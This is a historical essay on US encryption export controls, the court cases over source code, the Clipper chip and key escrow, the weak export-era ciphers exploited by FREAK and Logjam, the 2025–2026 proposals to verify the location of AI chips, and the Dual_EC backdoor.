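Prosecutors dropped the investigation of Zimmermann in January 1996 and gave no reasons. In a *News Release* (1996), his lawyer, Philip Dubois, suggested that Zimmermann might not have broken the law. He also suggested that the government might have feared a ruling that posting software on an American site was not an export, or that the export law was unconstitutional. Dubois warned that exporting cryptographic software was still illegal, and the prosecutors cautioned against reading any policy into their decision, so other programmers could not rely on it.

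Zimmermann thinks the investigation made PGP more popular. In 2004 Robert Morris Sr., who had retired from the NSA, told him that when PGP appeared, the agency was particularly worried that the source code could teach many people to write their own strong encryption software. If so, publishing the code had effects beyond PGP's own users, and whether the government dropped the case or won it would have made little difference to those effects.

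### Three lawsuits over source code

Phil Karn, a network engineer, tested the government's distinction between code on paper and code on a disk. In February 1994 he asked the State Department about *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that includes source code for several strong ciphers. The department ruled that he could export the book freely. A week later he asked about a floppy disk containing the same code, and officials classed it as a munition. His appeals within the department took until June 1995. In *The Applied Cryptography Case* (2000), Karn mocked the distinction because foreigners could type in the code from the book.

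Richey ruled against Karn in March 1996. He held that the law barred him from reviewing the designation, but he considered Karn's claim that the rule violated the constitutional right to free speech. Richey was willing to assume that source code was speech, but he found that the government was restricting the disk because of what it would let foreign intelligence targets do, not because of any idea it expressed. He therefore applied a lenient test that the Supreme Court had used to uphold a ban on burning draft cards. The test required the restriction to serve an important government interest and go no further than necessary, and Richey found that it met both requirements.

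Karn had objected that the same ciphers were already widely available abroad. Richey treated this as a disagreement with the President's foreign policy, which a court should not judge. He also thought it rational to treat the disk differently from the book, since Karn conceded that using the printed code took more time and effort. That extra effort would hardly have hindered a foreign intelligence service, which could have had someone type in the code.

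Daniel Bernstein had the advantage of wanting to publish his own research. As a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, he devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He built it around a one-way hash function, which turns data into a fixed-length code that nobody can practically reverse. Export rules controlled encryption but not hash functions, and Bernstein wanted to show that this distinction was absurd because a hash function could easily be turned into encryption. He had written an academic paper, fewer than four printed pages of source code, and instructions in English. The State Department told him he needed a licence for all three, and exempted the paper only after he sued.

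District judge Marilyn Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code was speech, and later found both the State Department's rules and the Commerce Department rules that replaced them unconstitutional. In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld her decision by two votes to one. Judge Fletcher wrote for the majority that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. Requiring them to get a licence before publishing was therefore a "prior restraint", a form of censorship that American courts rarely accept.

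The Supreme Court allows such licensing only if the restraint is brief, a court can review it quickly, and the censor must go to court and justify it. Under the export rules, officials had to decide within 90 days or refer the application to the President, who had no deadline. Rejected applicants could not go to court. Fletcher also found that the officials had no clear criteria for their decisions.

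She emphasised that the ruling was narrow and did not treat all software as expressive. Judge T. G. Nelson, who dissented, objected that most people who obtain encryption code want to protect their messages, not discuss how it works. He therefore considered the code more like a tool than speech, but would have let Bernstein argue that the rules were unconstitutional when applied to his own academic work. Nelson was surely right about most users, but his approach would have left each researcher to bring a separate case, which many could not afford.

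Bernstein's victory never took practical effect. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Patel had suspended her order during the appeal. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government changed the rules before the rehearing, and the case went back to Patel. She dismissed it in 2003, after a Justice Department lawyer assured her that officials would not enforce several parts of the new rules. According to *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (Bernstein, 2003), Patel did not decide whether those rules were constitutional, but said that Bernstein could return if the government threatened to enforce them against him.

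Peter Junger, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs needed a licence. It let him export a printed chapter of his textbook that contained encryption code, but said he might need a licence to export the same chapter electronically. A district court ruled against him because it considered the code's function more important than anything the code expressed.

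In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, reversed that decision. Chief Judge Boyce Martin compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate, and concluded that the First Amendment protects code. He added that national security can outweigh free speech if the government shows that the danger is real and that its rules reduce it. The evidence before the court did not settle whether the export rules met that test, and the rules had changed again, so the judges sent the case back without striking them down.

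### From one department to another

Late in 1996 President Clinton transferred control over exports of non-military encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Encryption was no longer legally a munition, but the rules for it were still stricter than those for other software. Fletcher noted that other software could escape control if it was already public, came from basic research, or was available from foreign suppliers, but none of these exceptions applied to encryption. Posting an encryption program on the internet counted as an export unless the author took adequate precautions to keep foreigners from getting it. Printed code remained exempt, although the government reserved the right to restrict pages that were easy to scan. Companies could get easier terms if they built in key recovery, which would let the authorities obtain a copy of the key.

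The transfer also delayed Karn's case. In *Karn v. U.S. Department of State* (1997), an appeals court sent the case back to the lower court so that a judge could consider the new rules.

American controls were less useful if customers could buy strong encryption elsewhere, so the US government tried to get other countries to adopt similar ones. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which 33 states founded in 1996, coordinates controls on arms and on civilian goods with military uses, though each member makes and enforces its own rules. In December 1998 the members agreed to control mass-market encryption products with keys longer than 64 bits. They also lifted controls on products with keys of up to 56 bits and left public-domain software uncontrolled.

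The Commerce Department dropped most of its restrictions on 14 January 2000. Companies could now sell retail encryption products with keys of any length to almost every country after a single technical review. Programmers could post publicly available source code without a licence if they told the government where it was. Martin pointed out that these were exceptions, and that the regulations still generally required a licence to export encryption anywhere except Canada. Karn let his lawsuit lapse because, for practical purposes, he had got everything he wanted.

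### What the controls achieved

The most influential official criticism was the National Research Council's 1996 study, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*. It concluded that the benefits of wider encryption outweighed the drawbacks. It recommended making products with 56-bit keys easy to export, but did not call for an immediate end to the controls.

Using the study's evidence, Vermeer (2024) concludes in the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* that the controls very likely limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption. Motivated users still obtained it, and these may have been the people who most worried the intelligence agencies. There is also some evidence that American software companies lost customers to foreign competitors. Encryption spread more slowly inside the United States too, which weakened Americans' security. Vermeer adds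 that the conflict left a lasting distrust of the government, especially the NSA.

Counts of foreign products support the point about motivated users. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (Hoffman et al., 1999) found 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, and at least 167 of those products used strong ciphers. *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) found 865 products, 546 of them from outside the United States.

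These counts show what a determined buyer could find, but not how many people used it. The 2016 survey is weak evidence about the 1990s because it came 16 years after the controls loosened. It is more relevant to whether new American restrictions would work, since customers could easily go elsewhere.

The controls had more effect on most people, who use whatever protection comes with their software. Netscape, for example, offered Americans a browser with 128-bit keys and foreigners one with 40-bit keys. Foreigners could have looked for something stronger, but most would have had no reason to know they needed it. The policy was thus a poor way to stop a spy or a well-organised criminal, but a better way to keep large amounts of ordinary foreign traffic readable, which also matters to an intelligence agency. Nobody outside the agencies can say how much useful information they gained from it.

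The controls were only part of the reason for the delay. In 2001, a year after they loosened, Zimmermann wrote that PGP was still "just about the only way anyone encrypts their email", and later attempts to bring secure email to the general public had limited success. Ordinary people evidently needed easier software as well as legal permission. The controls' effect on web browsers is clearer because the export rules directly limited the length of their keys.

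Export-grade encryption also outlasted the rules that created it. SSL, which protected web connections, included weak ciphers for export, and engineers carried them over into its successor, TLS. Will Price, an engineer at Network Associates, which by then owned PGP, accepted this as settled but urged colleagues not to "infect our protocols with such politics" in future designs.

In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK, which exploited these leftovers:

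1. A browser asks a website for a strong connection. An attacker on the network between them changes the request to ask for export-grade encryption instead.
2. If the website's server still supports the old option, it sends a 512-bit RSA key, which is short enough to factor.
3. Because of a bug, the browser accepts the weak key, even though it never asked for one.
4. The attacker factors the key, which took several hours and about $100 of rented computing power, and can then read or alter what passes between the browser and the website. Many servers reused the same key, so the attacker could use the result repeatedly.

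Researchers announced a similar attack, Logjam, two months later. It made the two sides of a Diffie-Hellman exchange use a 512-bit prime. Most of the work in computing a discrete logarithm depends only on the prime, and thousands of servers used the same few primes. After about a week of preparation for one prime, the researchers could break individual connections in about a minute. Roughly 8 percent of the million most popular websites were vulnerable.

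Cryptography favours defenders only when they use long enough keys. By design, the export limit denied foreigners that advantage, and 15 years later any attacker in the right place on a network could exploit the weak ciphers that remained, including against Americans. Vermeer also links export-grade ciphers to flaws that researchers found in 2023 in TETRA, a radio standard that emergency services use.

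### Who ended the controls

Zimmermann calls the outcome "a triumph of activism". Activists showed how easily code could leave the country. They also raised money, found lawyers who worked mostly for free, and kept the dispute in the news, and Karn testified before Senate and House panels. But showing that the controls were easy to evade was not enough to end them. Foreigners could buy PGP's code in a bookshop by 1995, and the controls lasted almost five more years.

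The courts contributed less directly to the collapse of the controls than people often suppose. When the government relaxed the rules in January 2000, no appeals court ruling against them was in force. The Ninth Circuit had withdrawn its opinion in Bernstein's case, and the Sixth Circuit did not decide Junger's until April. Still, the government twice changed its rules while Bernstein's case was pending, and each time the case had to continue under the new rules. Officials may have wanted to avoid a binding defeat, though the timing could equally reflect pressure from business.

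By the late 1990s, commercial pressure to loosen the controls was growing quickly. Banks, hospitals and online shops needed secure connections, and the software industry was worried about foreign competitors. The January 2000 rule let companies sell ordinary products with strong encryption abroad, which was what they most needed. It also let programmers post public source code, which had much less commercial value but was close to what Karn, Bernstein and Junger had asked for. The most likely explanation is that lost sales persuaded the government to loosen the controls, while the lawsuits helped extend the benefits to people with nothing to sell.

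The Commerce Department still wrote the rules and could change them again. Americans could object through Congress, the courts and their employers' lobbyists, but people in other countries, whose encryption the policy was meant to weaken, had none of these channels. Even Fletcher's opinion, the most favourable to publication, rested on Bernstein's right to speak rather than any right of foreigners to hear him.

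## The Clipper chip and other built-in access, 1993 to 2026

The export rules made strong encryption harder to get abroad, but they did not help police listen to calls between Americans. On 16 April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed Clipper, a microchip that manufacturers could build into telephones. The public would get a cipher far stronger than the Data Encryption Standard, and in return the government would keep a spare key to every device that used it, an arrangement called key escrow.

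AT&T had helped prompt the proposal by planning to sell a telephone attachment that encrypted calls with the older standard. Officials persuaded the company to use Clipper instead, and the Justice Department ordered about 9,000 of the attachments.

### How a Clipper call worked

Clipper encrypted calls with Skipjack, a cipher that the NSA had designed and kept secret. Skipjack's key had 80 bits, 24 more than the older standard's, so an attacker had about 17 million times as many keys to try. In 1993 the government let five outside cryptographers examine the cipher. They assumed that the price of computing would halve every 18 months. At that rate, the price would halve 24 times in 36 years, and a search for a Skipjack key would then cost what a search for a key of the older standard did in 1993.

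Every chip had a serial number and a permanent 80-bit "unit key". The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and a branch of the Treasury each held one part of that key. The designers made the two parts by combining the key with a random number. Suppose the key is 1011 and the random number is 0110. Writing a 1 wherever the two differ and a 0 wherever they match gives 1101. One agency keeps 0110 and the other keeps 1101, and comparing those two numbers in the same way gives back 1011. A thief who steals one number learns nothing about the key, because either number alone is consistent with every possible key. If the designers had cut the key in half, a thief with one half would have had only 40 bits left to search, which takes minutes.

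A call and a wiretap then worked like this:

1. The two telephones agree on a fresh 80-bit session key, and the chips use it to encrypt the conversation.
2. Each chip encrypts the session key with its unit key, adds its serial number, and encrypts the result with a "family key" that all Clipper chips share. It sends this package, the Law Enforcement Access Field, along with the call.
3. Police with a court order record the call. A special device containing the family key opens the field and reads the serial number.
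4. The police send the serial number to both agencies and certify that they have legal authority for the wiretap. Each agency releases its part of the unit key.
5. The device combines the parts, recovers the session key and decrypts the call.

The unit key never changed, so anyone who had it could read every call the chip encrypted. The Attorney General's procedures required police to stop decrypting calls when the court's permission ran out. But the procedures created no rights for the people under surveillance, and a defendant could not get evidence excluded on the grounds that officials had ignored the rules. Users had to trust the agencies to check the police and each other.

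### Why the bargain failed

Skipjack had to stay secret because companies could otherwise have built the cipher into products without the escrow. Secrecy required tamper-resistant hardware, which cost more than software, and buyers had to take the cipher's strength on trust. Many suspected a hidden weakness. After the NSA published the design in 1998, researchers soon found an attack on a version with 31 of its 32 rounds of scrambling, but nobody found a practical way to break the full cipher. The suspicion seems to have been wrong, though the public could not check this in 1993.

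In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that users could keep Clipper's encryption and defeat the escrow. Even without his discovery, a careful criminal could use something else, because the government promised that Clipper would be voluntary and PGP was already free. The police would mostly hold keys belonging to people who had no reason to avoid Clipper.

Foreign customers had good reason to refuse a telephone whose key the US government held, and Americans did not much want one either. By early 1996 AT&T had sold between 10,000 and 15,000 encrypting telephones in this line, including models without Clipper, and most of the Clipper models went to government customers. The attachments cost more than $1,000, so price must have put off some buyers who had no objection to escrow. Inman's remark that there was no demand for encryption may also have been partly true.

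In a *Time*/CNN poll in March 1994, 80 percent of Americans opposed Clipper once the pollsters had explained it. NIST had adopted the standard that February, although almost all of the roughly 320 comments it received were hostile. Congress never voted on it. The administration could impose the standard on federal agencies but could not make anyone else buy the chip, so customers had more influence over what happened to Clipper than the people who sent comments to NIST.

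### Escrow without the chip

The National Research Council pointed out in 1996 that Clipper was only one form of escrow, and that escrow was only one way to give outsiders "exceptional access" to encrypted information. After Clipper, officials tried other forms. In 1995 they offered to let companies export software with keys of up to 64 bits if it was "properly escrowed". The council noted that in December officials were still debating what the phrase meant.

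The next version was called key recovery. A company or a private agent could hold the spare key, and the scheme needed no secret cipher or special chip. In May 1996 an official paper proposed linking recovery to public-key certificates, the digital documents that show who owns each key. This would have solved the problem for which Diffie and Hellman had wanted a public directory, but users would have had to make their keys recoverable to get the government-backed certificates. That October the administration used the export rules as leverage, allowing companies to export products with 56-bit keys for two years if they promised to develop products with key recovery.

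Some customers wanted built-in access to stored files, because an employer needs to open an employee's files if the employee dies or forgets a password. The National Research Council accepted that people other than the original owner may have legitimate, lawfully authorised reasons to recover encrypted information. But companies rarely need to recover a telephone call or a message in transit, since they can usually ask the other party to repeat it. The police wanted access to those communications without either party knowing.

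By 1997 Louis Freeh, director of the FBI, was asking for compulsory access inside the United States. In September the House Intelligence Committee approved a bill that would have required encryption products sold in the country from 2000 to allow immediate access to readable text. The House Commerce Committee rejected a similar proposal the same month, and Congress passed neither. The administration gave up most of its leverage a year later, when it let companies export 56-bit encryption products without promising key recovery.

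### The case for access

A report on the dispute by the professional society for computer scientists (ACM, 1994) gave a chapter each to the law enforcement, national security and privacy views. The law enforcement and national security views deserve more attention than Clipper's critics usually gave them.

Congress had authorised wiretaps for serious crimes in 1968, provided a judge approved each one. Police used them against drug traffickers, organised crime and corrupt officials, and obtained evidence in the suspects' own words, which informants often could not supply. Officials argued that escrow would preserve this power without expanding it, since police would still need a judge's order. They said unbreakable encryption would in effect repeal part of the 1968 law without a vote. The NSA also feared that the foreign governments and terrorists it listened to would adopt ciphers that were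 popular in America.

Freeh's successors made the same case about smartphones and messaging. In 2015 FBI Director James Comey warned that investigators were "going dark" because companies had designed products they could not open even under a court order. Officials added that victims suffer when police cannot read a kidnapper's or child abuser's messages, and that a private company should not decide how much protection those victims get. The same reasoning underlies more recent orders against messaging and cloud services.

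Supporters of built-in access have a serious argument about collective agency. If voters want judges to be able to authorise searches, and a few engineers make such searches impossible, the engineers have taken a decision away from voters. But a key works for anyone who holds it. A future government with weaker courts would inherit the spare keys, and so would an occupying power. Voters can repeal a wiretap law, but they would find it much harder to be sure that every copy of a key was gone.

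Without built-in access, police can still seize a phone before it locks, obtain call records, or break into a suspect's device. Each of these methods costs more per suspect than asking for a key, and officials reasonably object that they fail in many cases. Critics see some merit in the cost, because it makes mass surveillance expensive. In 1996, the National Research Council recommended that the government try escrow on its own communications first, and thought it was too early to promote it aggressively.

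### A second way in

In May 1997 eleven cryptographers and security specialists, including Abelson, Anderson, Diffie, Rivest and Blaze, published *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*. Officials wanted access to almost all encrypted data, without the user's knowledge and within about two hours of a request at any time of day. The paper examined what it would take to provide that access, without arguing about whether police should have it.

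With ordinary encryption, an attacker can find the readable message in two places, the sender's device and the recipient's. Police access adds a third, and an attacker who reaches it can read many people's messages at once. The third place is harder to guard when police need access quickly. A key in a vault that takes two officials to open is fairly safe, but a key that thousands of police forces can request overnight has to sit in a connected system with many staff. The group also expected thousands of products and recovery agents, which would all have to work together without a serious mistake.

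Suppose, for illustration, that each key holder has a 1 percent chance of a serious breach each year, independent of the others. Clipper split each key between two agencies, so a thief would have had to breach both, and the chance of both being breached in the same year is one in 10,000. If 300 recovery agents each held complete keys, the chance of at least one breach in a year would be 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. Real breaches are not independent, and a breach at one agent would expose only that agent's customers. Still, splitting the keys was a real safeguard that a large recovery system might well have lacked.

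The same eleven specialists and four others returned to the subject in July 2015 in *Keys Under Doormats*. By then many services used forward secrecy, in which two devices make a fresh key for each conversation and destroy it afterwards. Someone who later steals a device's long-term key cannot use it to read earlier messages. Guaranteed access would require somebody to keep the old keys, or to encrypt copies of them with a permanent key that a thief could also steal. The group also asked which governments would get access. A company that opens messages for the US government would find it hard to explain to the Chinese government why it cannot do the same in China.

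Supporters of access can fairly point out that phone makers already guard secret keys that approve software updates, and almost nobody proposes abolishing updates even though theft of such a key could be disastrous. In 2018 Ray Ozzie, formerly Microsoft's chief software architect, proposed that phone makers protect access keys similarly and use them only on phones that police had physically seized. This would be much safer than the systems of the 1990s. But a company approves a handful of updates a year, while police might submit thousands of requests, and frequent use gives impostors and dishonest employees more chances to misuse the keys. Ozzie's proposal would also not give police the live calls and messages that Freeh wanted.

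Telephone wiretap systems offer some evidence about how secure built-in access is. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 made American telephone companies design their networks so that police with a court order could listen to calls. In October 2024, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several of those companies and might have reached the wiretap systems. A month later, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency confirmed that the hackers had copied information subject to court-ordered police requests. The hackers had also stolen customers' call records and intercepted the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics.

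A foreign intelligence service that knows whom the FBI is watching can warn its agents, so this knowledge could be more useful to it than many of the calls. A network without wiretap systems would not hold this information. To that extent the breach confirms the experts' prediction, but it does not show how much of the damage came from built-in access. Telephone companies carry ordinary calls unencrypted, so hackers with enough control of a network could steal records and listen to calls even without wiretap systems. The law also did not require companies to decrypt calls that customers had encrypted themselves, so there was no store of keys to steal.

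An earlier breach in Greece fits the experts' argument more closely, because the attackers used the access mechanism itself. In 2004 and 2005 unknown intruders at Vodafone Greece secretly switched on wiretapping software in the company's equipment and listened to about 100 people, including the prime minister. Neither case involved a key escrow system, and no country has run one for the general public long enough to measure its failure rate. The evidence supports the claim that access systems attract capable attackers, but it is too limited to show how often a well-built one would fail. In December 2024 the American government nevertheless advised senior officials and politicians to use end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message.

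### Knowing where a chip is

The argument about built-in access returned in 2025, this time over the chips that train and run AI. American rules restrict exports of the most advanced chips to China, but smugglers evade the rules. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, the leading AI chip company, said that year that there was no evidence of chips being diverted. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* disputed this and described vendors openly selling restricted chips at a market in Shenzhen.

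On 15 May 2025 eight members of the House introduced the Chip Security Act, as Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported. Before exporting a chip, chipmakers would have to include a way to verify its location. In one method, a trusted server "pings" the chip by sending it a random number, and the chip returns the number with a digital signature that only it can produce. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

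Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a message from Singapore to a chip in Shenzhen and the chip's reply take at least 26 milliseconds in total. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look further away, but cannot speed it up. The method fails if somebody copies the chip's secret key, because another machine could then reply in its place.

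The estimate is rough because cables do not run straight and networks add delays. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, puts the accuracy at about 50 miles. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate of about 20 miles at best from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Either is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen, but not from the Malaysian city across the strait. A ping also cannot show whether a Chinese company is renting the chip over the internet. Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026) reports that developers have demonstrated delay-based checks on Nvidia's H100 chips.

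In August 2025, days after the Chinese government summoned Nvidia over suspicions that its H20 chips could report their location or shut down remotely, the company published a response by its chief security officer, David Reber. He denied that the chips could do either and argued against building in any such feature. He said the industry had already learned this lesson from Clipper, and warned that hackers would exploit a secret way in or a "kill switch", a control that lets someone else disable the chip.

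CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* argues that embedding enforcement in American chips gives foreign competitors room to offer alternatives that customers trust more, and it cites Clipper as a warning of how such mandates can backfire abroad. This commercial part of the comparison holds up well, because a Chinese buyer in 2025 had much the same reason to distrust a chip that reported to Washington as a German buyer had to distrust a Clipper telephone in 1993.

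The technical comparison is weaker. Clipper let the authorities read a conversation, while a ping reveals only roughly where a chip is and creates no spare key that a thief could use to decrypt the owner's data. CNAS (2024), a defence think tank, also distinguished Clipper from useful hardware protections, such as a module that ensures a device runs only legitimate software. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds that honest owners could use location checks to prove that they had not passed their chips to someone else.

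The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, however, argues that verification would make the chips less secure. Any software that answers an outside server gives attackers one more thing to probe. How much that matters depends on what else the software can do, which differs considerably between drafts of the bill.

### What the bill would allow

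The original text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) covered much more than location. It directed the Commerce Department to study "workload verification", meaning checks on what a chip is being used to compute, and ways to change how a chip works if someone obtains it illegally. Verifying a chip's workload is much closer to reading content than checking its location is, so Nvidia's objection was stronger against this version.

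By July 2025 a redraft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), let exporters choose methods other than pings, such as data-centre inspections. Representative Bill Huizenga offered a later text for the annual defence bill. That text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), kept those alternatives and dropped the two most intrusive subjects from the list for study. It covers only data-centre chips in foreign countries. The Commerce Department would have a year to require a reliable way to check whether a chip had gone to a forbidden destination. The department could also keep a record of every covered chip's location and current user.

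The amendment does not plainly rule out kill switches, although supporters say the bill forbids them. It may not be read as directing the department to require a mechanism that hinders the chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a set area). But this does not ban the department from requiring one on its own initiative, and another clause preserves its existing enforcement powers. The amendment also lets the department require "enhanced" mechanisms after further study. Officials who demanded a kill switch would be acting without an instruction from Congress and would probably face a lawsuit.

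The record of locations and users could itself become a target for hackers, because it would show where much of the world's AI computing outside the United States is located and who uses it. As with the wiretap systems, hackers could learn something valuable without reading anyone's messages.

### Compulsory tracking in late 2026

The chip industry's main technical objection was much weaker by November 2026. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an interview in MIT Technology Review, reports that Nvidia's representatives had told Representative Bill Foster, a former chip designer and a cosponsor, "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster had nothing in writing, and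 Nvidia did not comment.

On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" providers outside the United States, newer companies that rent out AI computing, to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits, and it already covered more than 100,000 chips. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), it uses server data and communication delays. This makes Foster's account more believable. But Nvidia sells data-centre chips by the million, and Voltgrid News notes that the company gave no start date for the requirement. Smugglers are also unlikely to install the software, so the tool may be better at clearing honest customers than at finding stolen chips.

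Nvidia can fairly say that it has not built the kill switch Reber opposed. But Reber defended phone-tracking software by saying that phone owners choose to use it, and the new customers will not have that choice if they want Nvidia's chips.

Congress was close to acting too. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed, and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The act was therefore likely to pass, but its sponsors could still change the wording.

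If the bill passes, American legislators and companies will have set the terms for foreign data centres. The department would have to consult the public, and could vary the rules by region and customer or waive them if foreign chips gained too much ground. Foreign owners could comment, complain to their own governments or buy from someone else. Customers had real power over Clipper because they could use PGP or do without an encrypted telephone. Buyers who need the best AI chips have less of this power because few suppliers sell them.

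Foster wants to go further and intends to propose in 2027 that advanced chips need a licence to operate, which a system would verify before the chips could connect. Reuters' *US Lawmaker Targets Nvidia Chip Smuggling* described his earlier plan to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. Under the 2027 proposal, whoever issued the licences could withhold them from an owner who had paid for the chips and never moved them. It would no longer be enough to reply that location is not content, because the government would decide whether the chip could run at all.

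## Who held power once encryption was everywhere, 2000 to 2026

In 1988 Timothy May, a former Intel engineer, wrote a one-page forecast of what strong encryption would do to governments. He gave copies to like-minded people at a cryptography conference that year, and in September 1992 he read it to the founding meeting of the cypherpunks, programmers who hoped to win privacy by writing software instead of asking for laws. According to *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* (May, 1992), people would do business through untraceable messages, without learning each other's legal names. A trader's reputation would matter more than a credit rating. Governments would lose much of their power to tax and regulate, and encryption would change corporations as deeply as printing had changed the medieval guilds.

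May expected officials to object that drug dealers and tax evaders would use the technology, and he granted that many of these worries were valid. He also foresaw anonymous markets for stolen secrets and extortion. Six years later, in the *Cyphernomicon*, a guide to cypherpunk ideas, he wrote proudly that he had predicted anonymous communication and systems based on reputation.

Some of May's forecast came true after the American export rules loosened in 2000. From 2009 Bitcoin let strangers pay each other without a bank, and from 2011 a website called Silk Road used it to sell drugs. But the FBI closed Silk Road in 2013, and investigators learned to follow Bitcoin payments, which all appear in a public record. Rich countries still collect about a third of national income in tax, much as they did in 2000. The forecast was most wrong about corporations. Secure online payments helped some of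 them become the largest in history, and a handful came to decide how most people would encrypt.

### Protection that nobody had to switch on

The cypherpunks assumed that people would run encryption software themselves. The obvious choice was PGP, the free email program that had spread abroad in defiance of the export rules. In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, Whitten and Tygar (1999) tested whether newcomers could use PGP 5.0, which had an attractive graphical interface. The 12 participants were comfortable with email but knew little about security. Each played a political campaigner with 90 minutes to send secret plans to five colleagues. A third of them completed the task and a quarter accidentally exposed the secret, according to Kafura's course slides, *Usability Studies* (2009).

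Most of the trouble came from the idea of public keys. PGP users must encrypt a message with the recipient's public key, but seven of the twelve used their own. Twelve people is a small sample, and even if half of all users could have managed the task, four or fewer of the twelve would succeed about one time in five. But later tests also went badly. More than 15 years afterwards, researchers asked ten pairs of people to write to each other with Mailvelope, a newer PGP program, and nine pairs failed. BuzzFeed News reported that only one of the nine even managed to exchange keys. One participant said that outside the study they would have given up after five minutes and telephoned.

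Companies solved the problem by taking these steps away from the user. Browsers and websites agree on keys automatically. At the end of 2015, when a non-profit called Let's Encrypt began giving websites free certificates, about 40 percent of page loads in Firefox were encrypted. By 2020 more than 80 percent were. Google helped by ranking secure sites slightly higher in its search results and, from 2018, labelling the others "not secure" in Chrome.

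Messaging changed even faster. Apple had encrypted iMessage end to end since 2011, and in 2014 it began encrypting iPhones in a way that Apple itself could not undo. In April 2016 WhatsApp finished switching on end-to-end encryption for more than a billion people, most of whom had never asked for it. The method came from Open Whisper Systems, a small group with cypherpunk sympathies that also made the messaging app Signal. Activists had done much of the difficult design work, but the method reached the general public only when WhatsApp, a Facebook subsidiary, adopted it.

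WhatsApp distributes public keys through a directory, much as Diffie and Hellman proposed in 1976. Each phone creates its own pair of keys and sends the public one to WhatsApp's server, which passes it to the user's contacts. A dishonest operator could send out a false key and read the messages. Two users can rule this out by comparing a 60-digit number, but few do. Backups were another weakness, because for years WhatsApp and Apple stored copies of messages in forms that a cloud company could read. Users got the protection almost for free, but the companies still decided what it covered and whether to continue it.

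### How states adapted

An agency that cannot read a message can often still learn who sent it, to whom, when and from where. Encryption hides these details, called metadata, poorly because a network needs an address to deliver anything. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave journalists documents showing that the agency collected the call records of millions of Americans every day under a secret court order.

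Analysts could start with a suspect's number and follow its contacts for three steps. If everybody had 100 contacts and no two circles overlapped, the first step would reach 100 people, the second 10,000 and the third a million. Real circles overlap, so the true number would be smaller, but a search could still take in a great many strangers. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body, found no terrorism investigation in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a threat to the United States. Americans could debate the programme only because someone had illegally disclosed it. In 2015 Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection and left the records with the telephone companies.

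Other documents described ways around encryption. Under the PRISM programme, the NSA obtained emails and files from companies such as Google and Microsoft, which could decrypt what they stored and had to obey legal demands. The NSA and GCHQ also copied data from the private cables between Google's data centres, which Google had not been encrypting but soon began to encrypt.

The documents also revived an old suspicion about Dual_EC, a random number generator that the NSA had promoted and NIST had published as a standard in 2006. Encryption software uses random numbers to make keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can find the keys. Dual_EC relied on two public constants. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that whoever chose those constants could secretly know a number connecting them. The trick also works with small numbers:

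1. Everyone knows the prime 23 and the constants 5 and 10. Only the designer knows that 5^3 leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 23.
2. A device starts with the secret number 15. It outputs the remainder of 5^15, which is 19, and replaces its secret with the remainder of 10^15, which is 5.
3. The designer sees the output, 19, and calculates the remainder of 19^3. This is also 5, the device's new secret.
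4. The designer can now predict the next output, which is 20 (the remainder of 5^5), and every output after that.

The real generator used points on an elliptic curve and dropped 16 bits from each output, so the designer would have to try up to 65,536 possibilities, which a computer can do quickly. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid the company RSA $10 million in a contract that made Dual_EC the default in one of RSA's products. RSA denied knowingly weakening its software. NIST withdrew the generator in 2014.

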